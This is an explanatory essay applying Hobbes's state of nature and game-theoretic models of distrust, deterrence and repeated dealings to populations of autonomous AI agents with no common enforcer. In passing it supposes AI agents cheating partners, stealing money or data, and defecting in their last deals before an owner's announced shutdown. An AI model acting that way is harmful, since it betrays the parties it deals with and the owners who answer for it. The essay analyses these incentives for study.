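# Hobbes's State of Nature and Populations of Autonomous AI Agents

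## Hobbes's argument and the games used to restate it

The state of nature is a condition in which agents interact with no common power able to enforce agreements or punish attacks. Political philosophers use the idea to ask what government is for. Thomas Hobbes gave the best-known account in *Leviathan* (1651), where he argued that people in this condition fall into war with one another even if most would rather have peace. Hobbes had lived through England's slide into civil war, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy* recounts that he came to think virtually any government was better than civil war.

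Software agents built on AI models now write code, negotiate and send messages with little supervision, and some of the parties they deal with are agents working for other owners. If no single body has authority over all of them, Hobbes's argument may apply to them too, or something about them may make it fail.

### War without a common power

Hobbes starts from the claim that people are roughly equal in ability. One person may be stronger or cleverer than another, but never by enough to be safe, since the weakest can kill the strongest by plotting in secret or by joining with others who face the same danger. This equality gives people roughly equal hopes of getting what they want, and when two people want something they cannot both have, they become enemies. If someone plants a field or builds a house, others will probably join forces to take it, and perhaps the owner's life or liberty too.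 Whoever succeeds then faces the same danger from others.

Hobbes draws three causes of quarrel from this. Competition makes people attack for gain, diffidence (his word for distrust) for safety, and glory for reputation, even over a smile or a difference of opinion. Unlike the other two, distrust can make a person attack a neighbour even when that person only wants to be left alone.

Hobbes argues that people in the state of nature have nobody to call on for protection, and that nobody is strong enough to wait and absorb an attack. The most reasonable way to be secure is therefore to master other people, by force or trickery, until no remaining power is great enough to be a danger. Hobbes calls this "anticipation"; the modern term is a first strike, an attack made to forestall a feared attack. Another reason for anticipation is that some people enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their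 safety requires. Commentators call these people dominators, and call those who would be content within modest bounds modest agents. Modest agents cannot hold out for long by defence alone while dominators keep growing, so they have to grow as well.

It matters a good deal whether dominators are an additional reason for war or the only one that can explain it. Hobbes introduces them with the word "also", which suggests they are an additional reason. If so, something else has to explain why modest people would distrust each other so badly.

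Hobbes defines war as the whole period in which people are known to be ready to fight and have no assurance to the contrary, whether or not they are fighting at the time. He compares it to foul weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. Most of the harm comes from people's readiness to fight. Nobody farms, builds, trades by sea or studies, because nobody can count on keeping the results, and life is "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short". By this definition, an absence of attacks among a group of agents is not enough to show that they are at peace. They might still be at war if each is holding back only until it sees an opening.

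Hobbes answers readers who find this too dark by pointing out that they lock their doors at night and their chests even at home, although their country has laws and armed officers. He does not believe the whole world ever lived this way at once. His examples are civil wars, the peoples of "many places of America" (here he repeats a prejudice of his time), and kings, who face each other like gladiators with weapons pointed. He concedes that the kings' case is milder, because their forts and guns protect their subjects' work.

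### Why promises do not end it

People in this condition have every reason to make a truce, and Hobbes thinks they can see this. In chapter 14, *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts*, he derives two rules that any reasoning person would accept: seek peace as far as there is hope of getting it, and give up one's claim to everything if others will do the same. The second rule is conditional because anyone who disarms alone becomes prey to the others, and reason does not require that.

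The trouble is with timing. A covenant, in Hobbes's usage, is an agreement in which at least one party is to perform later and has to be trusted until then. Whoever performs first has no assurance that the other will follow, because words are too weak to restrain ambition, avarice and anger without the fear of some coercive power. In the state of nature, any reasonable suspicion therefore voids an agreement that rests on mutual trust. In chapter 15 Hobbes states how strong the coercive power has to be: the punishment must be greater than the benefit that people expect from breaking their word. (The same chapter has his reply to "the Foole", who thinks that breaking one's word is reasonable whenever it pays.)

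In chapter 17 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes writes that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". He also rejects some less drastic remedies. A small alliance gives no security, since a few extra fighters are enough to give the other side victory. A large crowd does no better if each member follows their own judgement, and a crowd that unites for a single war divides again once the enemy is gone. He concludes that the only remedy is for everyone to hand their power to one person or one assembly, the sovereign, which can then keep them all in awe.

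A common enforcer is any body that all agents are subject to and that can make it not worthwhile to break an agreement or attack others. Hobbes's sovereign is an extreme example because he held that its powers must be neither divided nor limited, but a reader can accept his case for an enforcer without accepting that claim.

Hobbes allows that some creatures need no ruler. Bees and ants live together peacefully, he writes, because the good of each does not differ from the good of all. They do not compete for honour, and they lack the speech with which people make good look like evil. He calls their agreement natural and says that human agreement is "by covenant only, which is artificial". His argument therefore does not cover every possible population, and it is open to dispute whether it covers machines.

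### Two games

Since the late 1950s philosophers have restated Hobbes's argument using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The basic tool is a payoff matrix, a table of what each party gets from each combination of choices. In the games here, two agents, A and B, can each cooperate (keep the peace, honour the deal) or defect (attack, break the deal). Each cell lists A's payoff first.

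| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A does better by defecting whatever B does, which makes defection A's dominant strategy. The same is true for B, so both defect and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 2 each from mutual cooperation.

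This is the prisoner's dilemma, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* uses the same numbers for it. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied the game at the Rand Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess. Mutual defection is its only Nash equilibrium, meaning a combination of choices from which no party can gain by changing its own choice alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains that only the order of the payoffs matters, with temptation highest, followed by reward, punishment and the lone cooperator's payoff. The entry adds that each player needs to know only its own payoffs to see that defecting is better.

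John Rawls called the state of nature the classic example of a prisoner's dilemma, and David Gauthier compared it to the problem of disarmament between states. Schaefer and Sohn (2021), in *Unravelling into war*, review these readings and object that Hobbes's modest people have no wish to attack a peaceful neighbour and do so only out of fear. Fear plays no part in the prisoner's dilemma, since defecting is best even against a partner who is certain to cooperate. Gregory Kavka's version, in which the same parties play repeatedly, adds reputation but still assumes that everyone would rather exploit a cooperator in any single round.

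Swapping the 3 and the 2 gives a game closer to the modest agent's problem.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A defects | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both agents now prefer mutual cooperation to any other outcome. If B cooperates, A does best to cooperate (3 against 2), and if B defects, A does best to defect (1 against 0), so neither choice is dominant. There are two Nash equilibria in which each agent makes a definite choice, one peaceful and one not, and the payoffs alone do not determine which of them the agents will reach. This is an assurance game, also known as the stag hunt after Rousseau's hunters, who can catch a stag together but are each tempted to settle for a hare in case the others wander off.

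What A should do depends on how likely B is to cooperate. Call that probability p. Cooperating brings A 3 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so 3p on average. Defecting brings 2p + 1(1 − p), which is 1 + p. Cooperating is better when 3p > 1 + p, that is, when p is above one half. An agent that thinks its neighbour slightly more likely to attack than not will attack, though it wants peace and the neighbour may want peace too. (Here the sizes of the payoffs matter and not only their order; other numbers would move the threshold.)

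An agent with the first set of payoffs is an unconditional defector, which defects whatever it expects the other to do, while an agent with the second set is a conditional cooperator, which cooperates if it thinks the other is likely enough to do the same. Michael Moehler has argued that Hobbes's problem is purely one of assurance among conditional cooperators. Schaefer and Sohn agree that trust is central but think his game proves too little. Mutual cooperation is one of its equilibria, so it doesn't show that war is inevitable, and real parties could talk first or move in turn. It also leaves out the dominators, whom Hobbes plainly included. Their objection seems correct, and it means that neither matrix by itself reproduces Hobbes's conclusion. To reproduce it, a model has to let agents be unsure which sort of agent they are facing.

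### The security dilemma

Both games treat defection as a single act, but frightened parties often do things other than attack, such as arming, gathering allies or seizing a position that is easier to defend. These actions can create a security dilemma, in which what one party does to be safe makes others less safe, so parties who want peace may still arm or attack. *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (Herz, 1950) describes this process among groups that live side by side without being united under a higher authority. Each group gathers power to escape the power of the others, which makes the others less secure, so they prepare for the worst and the process repeats.

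*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) is the standard treatment of the idea in international relations. Jervis contrasts states with householders, who can put bars on their windows without alarming anyone but burglars. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy of that size could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies, whatever Britain intended. Jervis adds that a state that is content today cannot bind its future leaders to stay content, so other states get only limited reassurance even if they judge its present aims correctly.

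On Jervis's account, the harm from being exploited drives the dilemma more than anything else. In the assurance game, if the lone cooperator's payoff drops from 0 to −8, to represent a betrayal that the victim barely survives, cooperating has the higher expected payoff only if p is above nine tenths. Jervis gives the example of a hunter who will starve without food that day and so chases the rabbit, however much he trusts his companions. Parties that can withstand being cheated once are in a much easier position, because they can wait and see what the other does. Jervis thinks this is one of the main reasons why relations between states are less brutal than Hobbes's state of nature, since states are harder to kill than people.

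### Agents without an enforcer

An autonomous AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts on the world or on other agents without approval for each step. A population is a group of these agents whose actions affect one another, typically with different owners and instructions. One example is the agents on Moltbook, a discussion forum that opened in January 2026, where AI agents write the posts and comments and humans are only supposed to read. Many of these agents run on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model handle email, files and web browsing from its owner's computer.

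The forum's operator is something like a common enforcer inside the forum, because it can delete accounts. It has no power over what the same agents do to each other by email or in a marketplace. Courts would come closer to being a common enforcer for all the agents if they could find and fine the owner of any agent that misbehaved. So would a payment service that held a deposit from every agent and kept the deposits of those that cheated. Hobbes's tests for each body are whether it reaches all the agents and whether it can take away more than an agent would gain by breaking an agreement.

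The matrices make the second test quantitative. Suppose an enforcer takes an amount f from any agent that defects. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting gains 1 whatever the other agent does, so any f above 1 makes cooperation dominant and any f below 1 leaves defection dominant. If the enforcer catches only one defection in four, f has to exceed 4. In the assurance game, even a weak enforcer helps. Cooperating is the better choice there when p exceeds (1 − f)/2, so a penalty of one half lowers the required trust from one half to one quarter. How strong an enforcer AI agents would need therefore depends on which game's payoffs most of them have.

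The question is whether autonomous AI agents with no common enforcer would end up in a state of war, as Hobbes defined it, or could find another way to peace. There are five main answers. The first is Hobbes's own, that distrust is enough to bring on war even among agents that mostly want peace, and that only a common enforcer can remove that distrust. Theorists of repeated games reply that agents who expect to meet again can punish betrayal themselves, and so leave the betrayer worse off. A third view is that agents may keep their covenants without an enforcer if, unlike people, they can read one another's code or bind themselves in ways that others can check. A fourth is that agreements need enforcement but not a ruler, since many parties can share the work of enforcing them, or designers can build the rules into the environment where the agents meet. The fifth is that AI agents may not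 be in Hobbes's situation at all, because they may not be equal, fear death or compete for the same things.

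## Without an enforcer, distrust is enough for war

Aggressive agents will obviously fight if nothing stops them, but Hobbes's claim that distrust is enough to cause war is harder to prove. Schaefer and Sohn set out the conditions a model would have to meet to prove it. The agents must have different preferences, and their uncertainty about one another must change how they act. War must be the only equilibrium, and it must occur even without dominators. They also want a deductive proof rather than a computer simulation, because Hobbes based his method on geometry.

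### Fear in the simple games

Rawls and Gauthier model Hobbes's state of nature as a prisoner's dilemma, in which fear plays no part. If the game is repeated, as it is in Kavka's and Jean Hampton's accounts, peace is possible as well as war.

Moehler (2009), in *Why Hobbes' State of Nature is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game*, made fear central to his account of the state of nature. He based this reading on Hobbes's treatment of the duty to lay down one's claims and the duty to keep covenants as separate laws of nature. In his example, an agent gets 4 from mutual peace, 3 from attacking a peaceful neighbour, 0 from a fight and −2 from being attacked while peaceful. Cooperating is then better only if the neighbour is more than two-thirds likely to cooperate. An agent that puts the chance at 60% will attack, even though it prefers mutual peace to any other outcome.

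The game still has a peaceful equilibrium as well as a warlike one. Attacking is the better choice for an agent that puts the chance of cooperation at one half, which makes the warlike equilibrium what game theorists call risk-dominant, and one might argue that the agents would therefore settle on it. Schaefer and Sohn report that evolutionary models generally favour the risk-dominant outcome, but that people in experiments overwhelmingly reach the peaceful one once they can talk to each other. So if every agent wants peace and all of them know it, fear makes war possible but not inevitable.

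In *Hobbes and game theory revisited*, Eggers (2011) argues that the assurance game can still lead to war because Hobbes's people would reason by maximin, choosing the action whose worst possible result is the least bad. The worst result of staying peaceful is to die or be enslaved without a fight, so they attack. This argument seems too quick, because maximin ignores probabilities. An agent that followed it would attack a neighbour even if the chance that the neighbour was hostile were one in a million. It is also doubtful that attacking is the safe option. Moehler cites Kavka's objection that whoever strikes first invites defensive violence and becomes the person everyone else has most reason to eliminate.

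A better point in the same article is that different encounters have different payoffs. Two modest people are in an assurance game, and two dominators are in a prisoner's dilemma. When a modest person meets a dominator, the modest one would like peace but the dominator will attack regardless. Eggers also argues that some encounters have no peaceful outcome to trust in. Suppose two people need the same food to survive and there is not enough to share. Whoever gives way dies, even if both do, so each fights for a chance of living. He calls this a zero-sum game, in which whatever one side gains the other loses.

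Such contests matter even if they are rare. Food only has to run short in some places at some times for people who foresee this to try to build up stocks, by force if necessary, so that they never depend on something another person holds. *The Explanation of Conflict in Hobbes's Leviathan* (Piirimäe, 2006) argues that the same competition arises without any shortage of food. People can keep what they have only if they have more power than others, so there can never be enough power to satisfy everyone.

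Even the starving pair could do better by drawing lots than by fighting, since each would have the same chance of living and the winner would be uninjured. But the loser of the draw has nothing to lose by fighting, and without an enforcer, nobody can hold the loser to the result. Zero-sum contests therefore strengthen Hobbes's case, but only for agents that cannot do without what they are competing for.

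Some commentators doubt that an expected attack is a reason to attack. Gabriella Slomp and Manfredi La Manna describe the state of nature as a game of chicken. Piirimäe explains that each side in such a game would rather submit than fight. An agent therefore backs down if it expects the other to attack, so more distrust means less fighting. Eggers replies that someone who waits to be attacked may be dead before they can submit. The answer probably depends on what an attack does. A software agent that can close a connection and walk away with small losses is closer to playing chicken than Hobbes's farmer is. The models that follow all assume, with Eggers, that for most agents the best response to an expected attack is to attack.

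### How few dominators are enough

In Hun Chung's 2015 model, unlike in the simple games, some agents are modest, others are dominators, and no agent knows which type it has met. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2025), a survey of how imperfect information leads to conflict, uses "mistrust" only for this uncertainty about what an opponent is like. It uses "misperception" for uncertainty about what the opponent did, and "misunderstanding" for cases where neither side can be sure how the other saw its actions.

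The assurance game from earlier can illustrate the effect, with numbers that are not Chung's. A modest agent gets 3 from mutual peace, 2 from attacking a peaceful neighbour and 1 from a fight. It loses L if it stays peaceful and the neighbour attacks. Suppose a share q of agents are dominators, who always attack, and every other modest agent cooperates, which is the assumption most favourable to peace. Cooperating then brings 3(1 − q) − Lq on average, and attacking brings 2(1 − q) + q, so cooperating is better only if q is below 1/(2 + L).

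| Loss L to a lone cooperator | Share of dominators above which modest agents attack |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 8 | 10% |
| 98 | 1% |

Above the limit, every modest agent attacks, and war is the only equilibrium. Below it, peace among the modest agents is possible but not guaranteed, because each still attacks if it expects the others to. An agent that risks only one small payment in a deal has an L close to 0 and can tolerate many cheats. An agent that has to hand over its owner's passwords is nearer the bottom of the table and can tolerate fewer.

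According to Schaefer and Sohn, Chung proves that war is the only equilibrium if either a substantial share of agents are dominators or agents value their lives to an arbitrarily high degree. The second condition is like letting L grow without limit, so that any share of dominators is too large. Schaefer and Sohn object that Hobbes did not think people value their lives this way. He called death the greatest of evils but added that pain can lead people to count it among the goods. Someone who put an unlimited value on survival would also refuse to help anybody if it involved the slightest risk, which is not how people behave. With any finite L, a small enough share of dominators does no harm in this model.

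Peter Vanderschraaf's simulation in *War or peace?* (2006) produced war with fewer dominators by changing how the agents decide. He thought it unrealistic to assume that agents in anarchy know what kinds of others there are. His agents have preferences that vary at random, meet partners they know nothing about, and change their behaviour as they learn what works best for them. The modest agents gradually come to imitate the few dominators. Schaefer and Sohn report that any share of dominators, however tiny, was enough to upset the peace. They add that for a wide range of settings peace broke down only if there were some dominators, except when modest agents often attacked by accident. Vanderschraaf is more cautious in his own summary, where he says that the agents end in peace or in war depending on how they start out, and are "liable" to end in war even if few of them are dominators. He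 thinks war is inevitable in most realistic circumstances, but this is a judgement about which starting points are realistic, which the simulation cannot settle.

### Fear of being feared

An agent may attack because it fears a dominator. It may also attack because it fears that a modest neighbour, unsure whether the agent is a dominator, will strike first out of fear. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether such fears could multiply a small initial chance of attack between two rational sides into a large one. *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) describes a model in which this happens.

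Two agents simultaneously decide whether to attack. Attacking has a cost c, which differs from agent to agent, and each agent knows only its own. An agent that attacks a peaceful neighbour gains μ, and the neighbour loses d, which is larger than μ. If both stay peaceful, both get 0. An agent with c below μ is an unconditional defector, since it would attack even a neighbour it knew to be peaceful. An agent with c above d is an unconditional cooperator, since it would stay peaceful even if it were certain that the other would attack. An agent with c between μ and d is a conditional cooperator.

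If the chance that the neighbour attacks is q, attacking brings (1 − q)μ − c on average and staying peaceful brings −qd. An agent therefore attacks when c is below μ + q(d − μ). Suppose μ is 1, d is 10, and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 9, so that an agent attacks when c is below 1 + 9q. One agent in nine has a cost below 1 and attacks whatever it expects its neighbour to do. So q is at least 1/9, and every agent with a cost below 2 should attack. That raises q to at least 2/9, so every agent with a cost below 3 should attack. Each step adds another ninth of the population, and after the ninth step everyone attacks, including the eight agents in nine who would have preferred to leave a peaceful neighbour alone.

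This population has no unconditional cooperators, because no agent's cost is as high as 10. If costs are instead spread evenly between 0 and 12, one agent in twelve is an unconditional defector and one in six is an unconditional cooperator. Fear spreads as before but stops when a third of the population is attacking. When costs are evenly spread, the share that attacks equals the share of unconditional defectors divided by the combined share of unconditional defectors and unconditional cooperators. For example, if 1% of agents are unconditional defectors, everybody attacks when there are no unconditional cooperators, but only 10% attack when 9% of agents are unconditional cooperators.

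Hobbes would say that nobody sane belongs to that 9%, since reason does not require people to leave themselves open to attack. An engineer could build an AI agent that never strikes first, whatever it expects. But its owner would bear the losses from every attack on it, while the whole population would benefit from its calming effect, so owners acting separately would probably build too few such agents.

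The outbreak of the First World War is a plausible example. Germany's plan required it to defeat France within six weeks, before Russia could fully mobilise. When Russia mobilised in July 1914, Germany attacked France, despite Russian assurances that the mobilisation was not aimed at Germany. Baliga and Sjöström, who draw on Henry Kissinger's history of diplomacy, admit that such interpretations are always open to dispute, because fear is usually mixed with other motives such as greed and honour.

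In a related model by Baliga, Sjöström and David Lucca, leaders answer to their citizens. The leader of what they call a limited democracy loses office if attacked while staying peaceful, but never for attacking. This adds the value of staying in office to the loss d. In the population with costs up to 12, adding 3 raises d to 13, so no unconditional cooperators are left and everyone attacks. An AI agent is in the same position if its owner would replace it for being cheated but not for cheating.

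### Whether talking helps

An agent's claim to want peace is hard to trust, because every agent, including one that is about to attack, wants its neighbour to stay peaceful and so has a reason to claim good intentions. Baliga and Sjöström show that talk can still work, though indirectly. In their model, each agent says "hawk" or "dove" before choosing, and nothing binds it to what it says.

- Agents with a high cost of attacking say "dove" and mean it.
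- Agents with a very low cost also say "dove", so as to catch the sincere ones off guard.
- Agents between these two groups, which are fairly tough but would rather not attack a peaceful neighbour, say "hawk".

The fairly tough agents say "hawk" because they most want to know what the other will do. If both agents say "hawk", each learns that the other is not an unconditional defector, and neither attacks. If one says "hawk" and the other says "dove", both know that there will be a fight. If both say "dove", the sincere ones can stay peaceful, because the fairly tough agents, whose fear would have spread to them, have said "hawk" instead.

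Baliga and Sjöström prove that this exchange can make peace almost certain if μ is small enough, so that unconditional defectors are very rare. In the population with costs up to 9, reducing μ from 1 to 0.01 leaves about one unconditional defector in 900 agents. Everyone still attacks without messages, but about four in five pairs stay at peace when they exchange them. With μ at 1, one agent in nine is an unconditional defector, their equations have no solution, and such messages do nothing. There is also always an equilibrium in which everyone ignores the messages. Hobbes was therefore wrong to think that words alone could never secure peace, but he may have been right about populations in which dangerous agents are not rare.

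Public statements can also make war more likely. The same authors add a provocateur who wants one agent, A, to attack another, B, and who knows A's cost of attacking. His only power is to make a public statement. He makes a hostile one only when A is undecided, because that is when it will work. B becomes more afraid, A expects this, and both become more likely to attack. Knowing his aim doesn't protect A and B, because each expects the other to react and so can't safely ignore him. His silence is also harmful, since it may mean that A is already aggressive and needs no encouragement. Every type of A and B is worse off for his presence. If AI agents all read the same public forum, one hostile account with no other power could act as the provocateur.

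### Unravelling among modest agents

The unconditional defectors in Baliga and Sjöström's model are there to represent Hobbes's dominators. Schaefer and Sohn try to do without dominators altogether. They separate what an agent receives from how much it likes receiving it. The resources follow a prisoner's dilemma, with $2 each for mutual cooperation, $1 each for mutual defection, and $3 and $0 when one side exploits the other. But agents also care how they compare with their partner. A modest agent's satisfaction is its own money minus α times the gap between the two, where α is zero or more and measures its modesty. (Dominators have a negative α, and being ahead adds to their satisfaction.)

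An agent with an α of 0 cares only about its own money and always defects. Every agent with an α below 1/3 also always defects, because exploiting a cooperator gives it 3 − 3α, which is more than the 2 it would get from mutual cooperation. These agents defect because they mind inequality too little to pass up the extra dollar, not because they take pleasure in conquest. An AI agent instructed only to maximise its owner's return would be one of them.

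Agents with an α of 1/3 or more are conditional cooperators. If a share p of the population cooperates, such an agent gets 2p − 3α(1 − p) on average from cooperating and 3(1 − α)p + (1 − p) from defecting. The two are equal when p is 1/2 + 1/(6α), which is the lowest cooperation rate at which the agent will cooperate. This threshold is 100% for an α of 1/3, 83% for an α of 0.5, and 67% for an α of 1. No agent cooperates if it expects less than half of the others to, however large its α is.

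Schaefer and Sohn then spread α evenly between 0.2 and 1, so nobody in the population is a dominator. One agent in six has an α below 1/3 and will defect, so the cooperation rate cannot exceed 0.83. Agents with an α below 0.5 need a higher rate than that to cooperate, so they defect too, and the highest possible rate falls to 0.625. But even the most modest agent needs a rate of 0.67, so nobody cooperates and war is the only equilibrium.

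They compare this to George Akerlof's account of the used-car market, where buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad ones lower their offers until the owners of good cars stop selling. Both problems come from hidden information. If these agents could observe one another's α, about 69% of pairs would consist of two conditional cooperators and could keep the peace.

Cooperation can collapse even if there are no unconditional defectors, as long as all the agents believe that one in six of them is one. This makes the argument stronger in one way, because the belief can be false. But it also requires the agents to follow the reasoning to the end and trust the others to do the same. If every agent stopped after the first step and expected a cooperation rate of 0.83, 62.5% of them would cooperate.

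Agents could also end up at war through experience rather than reasoning. Suppose everyone cooperates at first, and each agent then responds to the cooperation rate it saw in the previous round. The rate falls from 100% to 83%, then to 62.5%, then to zero. In this population, both short-sighted learners and perfect reasoners end up at war, which matters for a dispute about how to model agents realistically. Schaefer and Sohn find the learning rules in simulations too short-sighted to be realistic, while Vanderschraaf finds it unrealistic to assume perfect reasoners.

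### How much depends on the population

Schaefer and Sohn go beyond the example and prove that if α is spread evenly from any value below 1/3 up to 1, war is the only equilibrium, however few unconditional defectors this puts in the population. They add that the exact payoffs do not matter, as long as the resources are ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma and every agent would rather defect if it is sure the other will. They also require, roughly, that the population not be too altruistic, which they regard as a fairly weak condition. In a more altruistic population, some cooperation can survive.

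It is stronger than it sounds. The table uses their payoffs and formula and changes only the range over which α is evenly spread.

| Range of α | Unconditional defectors | Stable rate of cooperation | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 1 | 16.7% | 0% | |
| 0.32 to 1 | 2.0% | 0% | |
| 0.2 to 1.9 | 7.8% | 0% | |
| 0.2 to 2 | 7.4% | 83%, or 0% | 78% |
| 0.32 to 2 | 0.8% | 99%, or 0% | 70% |

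With α between 0.2 and 2, the unconditional defectors limit the cooperation rate to 93% at most. Some of the more wary agents then defect too, which lowers the rate to 89%, then 88%, then 86%. Each fall is smaller than the last because fewer agents have thresholds in the range the rate has just crossed, and the rate settles at 83%. At that point every agent is making the right choice, whether it cooperates or defects. So a population with more than 7% unconditional defectors can keep cooperating, while one with 2% cannot if α goes no higher than 1. An upper limit of 1 on α is the highest at which any share of unconditional defectors, however small, is certain to cause war.

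This cooperation is fragile. The agents settle at 83% only if they begin by expecting more than 78%. If a scare leads them to expect 75%, the rate falls to 74%, 73%, 70% and 65%, and two steps later nobody cooperates. Reducing the top of the range from 2 to 1.9 permanently ends cooperation, although it barely changes the number of unconditional defectors. Even at 83%, an agent that cooperates has a one in six chance of being attacked at each meeting. Hobbes might well have called that war too, because he defined war by the lack of assurance.

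The populations that collapse do so because nearly all their conditional cooperators need to be very sure of the others, so when a few agents defect, nobody is willing to keep cooperating with slightly less trust. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, too, fear takes over the whole population only if no agents would keep the peace whatever the others did. Schaefer and Sohn exclude such agents by assuming that everyone prefers to defect against someone who is certain to defect.

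Schaefer and Sohn acknowledge that none of the models they compare makes war the only outcome unless the population includes at least one unconditional defector or, as in Vanderschraaf's simulation, modest agents often attack by mistake. (They avoid calling their unconditional defectors dominators, but other writers use the word for any agent that would attack a peaceful partner.) Agents need some reason to distrust each other, and if they all want peace and know this about each other, both peace and war are possible.

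The strongest defensible version of the Hobbesian position therefore applies to strangers who meet once, cannot see one another's motives and have no common enforcer. Among them, a few unconditional defectors, or just a shared belief in them, will bring about war if most of the others cooperate only when they are nearly certain of cooperation in return. Hobbes thought people were this wary because a mistake could get them killed. How wary AI agents are depends on their training, their instructions and what they stand to lose. To find out whether a given population of them is in danger, one has to know both how many agents attack and how likely the rest must think cooperation is before they will cooperate themselves.

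## Repeated dealings can keep the peace

Agents that expect to meet again can punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate with the partner that cheated them, which strangers who meet only once cannot do. Many theorists think this threat can replace a common enforcer, and Hobbes himself relied on a version of it.

### Hobbes's reply to the Foole

The Foole, the promise-breaker in chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, has the strongest case for breaking an agreement when the other party has already done its part. He has what he wanted from the deal, so he would only lose by keeping his promise.

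Hobbes replies that nobody in a condition of war can survive without allies. A person who breaks a covenant shows that he thinks it reasonable to deceive those who help him, and he "cannot be received into any society, that unite themselves for peace and defence" unless its members make a mistake. They may well make one, but he could not have counted on it, and Hobbes thinks a reckless act does not become reasonable because it turns out well.

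The punishment here is exclusion, which allies can impose without a sovereign. *Covenants and reputations* (Vanderschraaf 2007) credits Gregory Kavka and Jean Hampton with the objection that if Hobbes's reply succeeds completely, people need no government to make them keep their covenants. Michael Taylor welcomed that conclusion in *Anarchy and Cooperation* (1976). He argued that people who deal with one another repeatedly can cooperate without a state, and that a state can weaken their willingness to do so.

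Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) popularized the idea. Axelrod invited researchers to submit programs for a computer tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas. The winner was Tit for Tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. PhilArchive's summary of the book describes Tit for Tat as the simplest and most cooperative program entered.

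### How much the future has to count

In an iterated prisoner's dilemma, the same two agents play the game repeatedly. The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the next round matters relative to the present one, accounting for the chance that the game continues.

In the prisoner's dilemma from earlier, each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose both agents cooperate until one of them defects, and then both defect for good. An agent that defects gains 1 now (3 instead of 2) and loses 1 in every later round (1 instead of 2). Those later losses are worth δ + δ² + δ³ + …, which equals δ/(1 − δ). Defecting therefore brings no net gain when δ/(1 − δ) is at least 1, which means δ is at least 1/2.

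The threshold is the same against Tit for Tat, which forgives. An agent that cheats once and then returns to cooperating gains 1 and loses 2 in the following round, so it comes out ahead only if δ is below 1/2. If δ reflects only the chance of another round, a value of 1/2 means that the agents play two rounds on average, so cooperation does not require a very long relationship.

It still requires some trust, because an agent that starts by cooperating may be facing one that always defects. With δ at 0.9, the total payoffs over the relationship are as follows.

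| | B cooperates until betrayed | B always defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates until betrayed | 20, 20 | 9, 12 |
| A always defects | 12, 9 | 10, 10 |

Repetition has turned a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, the kind of problem that Hobbes's modest agents face. This one is much easier, because A should start by cooperating if it thinks the chance that B will do the same is more than one in nine, compared with one in two in the one-round assurance game.

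This is because A suffers only one bad round if B betrays it. If the lone cooperator lost 98 in that round instead of getting 0, A would have to be about 93% sure of B before cooperating. So repeated dealings are a good answer to distrust only when agents can start with small stakes.

### Why the folk theorem predicts neither peace nor war

Steady cooperation is only one of the outcomes that repetition makes possible. In this game, an agent can guarantee itself at least 1 a round by always defecting. The folk theorem states that if δ is close enough to 1, any pattern of play that gives both agents more than this on average can be an equilibrium. (Game theorists gave it that name because they all knew it before anyone published it, although Vanderschraaf traces the first such result to John Nash in 1950.)

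Some of these patterns are unfair. Suppose A exploits B in every third round and they cooperate in the other two. Any departure from this pattern leads to permanent mutual defection. B averages 4/3 a round and A averages 7/3. Mutual defection would bring B only 1 a round, so B puts up with the arrangement if δ is above about 0.83. Vanderschraaf finds similar equilibria in whole communities, where some members sometimes cheat others and the victims tolerate it because starting a cycle of punishment would leave them worse off.

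Permanent war is also an equilibrium, whatever δ is. If B will defect in every round, A can do no better than to defect in every round too. So although the folk theorem shows that agents without an enforcer can avoid war, it gives no reason to expect that they will. Vanderschraaf concludes that "rationality alone does not explain reciprocal cooperation". Agents also need to expect cooperation from each other, and this expectation has to come from something else, such as custom, past experience or (for AI agents) training.

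### A last round that everyone can see coming

The threat of retaliation fails if both agents know when they will stop dealing with each other. Suppose they have agreed on exactly 100 transactions. Neither can retaliate after the 100th, so both defect in it. Both know this in advance, so nothing they do in the 99th can affect the 100th, and they defect in the 99th too. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, applies to the 98th and so on back to the first.

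Kavka saw that the backward-induction argument threatens Hobbes's reply to the Foole, because people don't live for ever. The argument applies even if the agents don't know the exact number of rounds, as long as they all know that nobody will ever make more than, say, a million deals, and all know that the others know it. An AI agent is in this position if its owner has hired it for a fixed number of jobs or will switch it off on an announced date.

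This argument is fragile, like the unravelling among modest agents, because it depends on everyone following the reasoning to the end. David Kreps and three colleagues proved in 1982 that rational agents can cooperate for most of a long game and defect only near the end if there is even a small chance that a partner is playing Tit for Tat. An agent with a fixed end date is therefore likely to be most dangerous in its last few deals. An owner who will still need partners after the agent is gone has a reason to prevent these late defections if others hold the owner responsible for them.

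### Finding out who cheated

Two agents that deal only with each other always know who cheated. In a large population, agents keep meeting new partners, and a cheat has reason to worry only if those partners hear about the cheating. E-International Relations' *The Enduring Importance of Hobbes in the Study of IR* points out that Hobbes does not say whether different alliances tell each other about defectors. If they don't, a cheat could move from one alliance to the next. The article answers that such a person could take only what they could carry and would risk death each time. But an agent that steals money or data can take much more.

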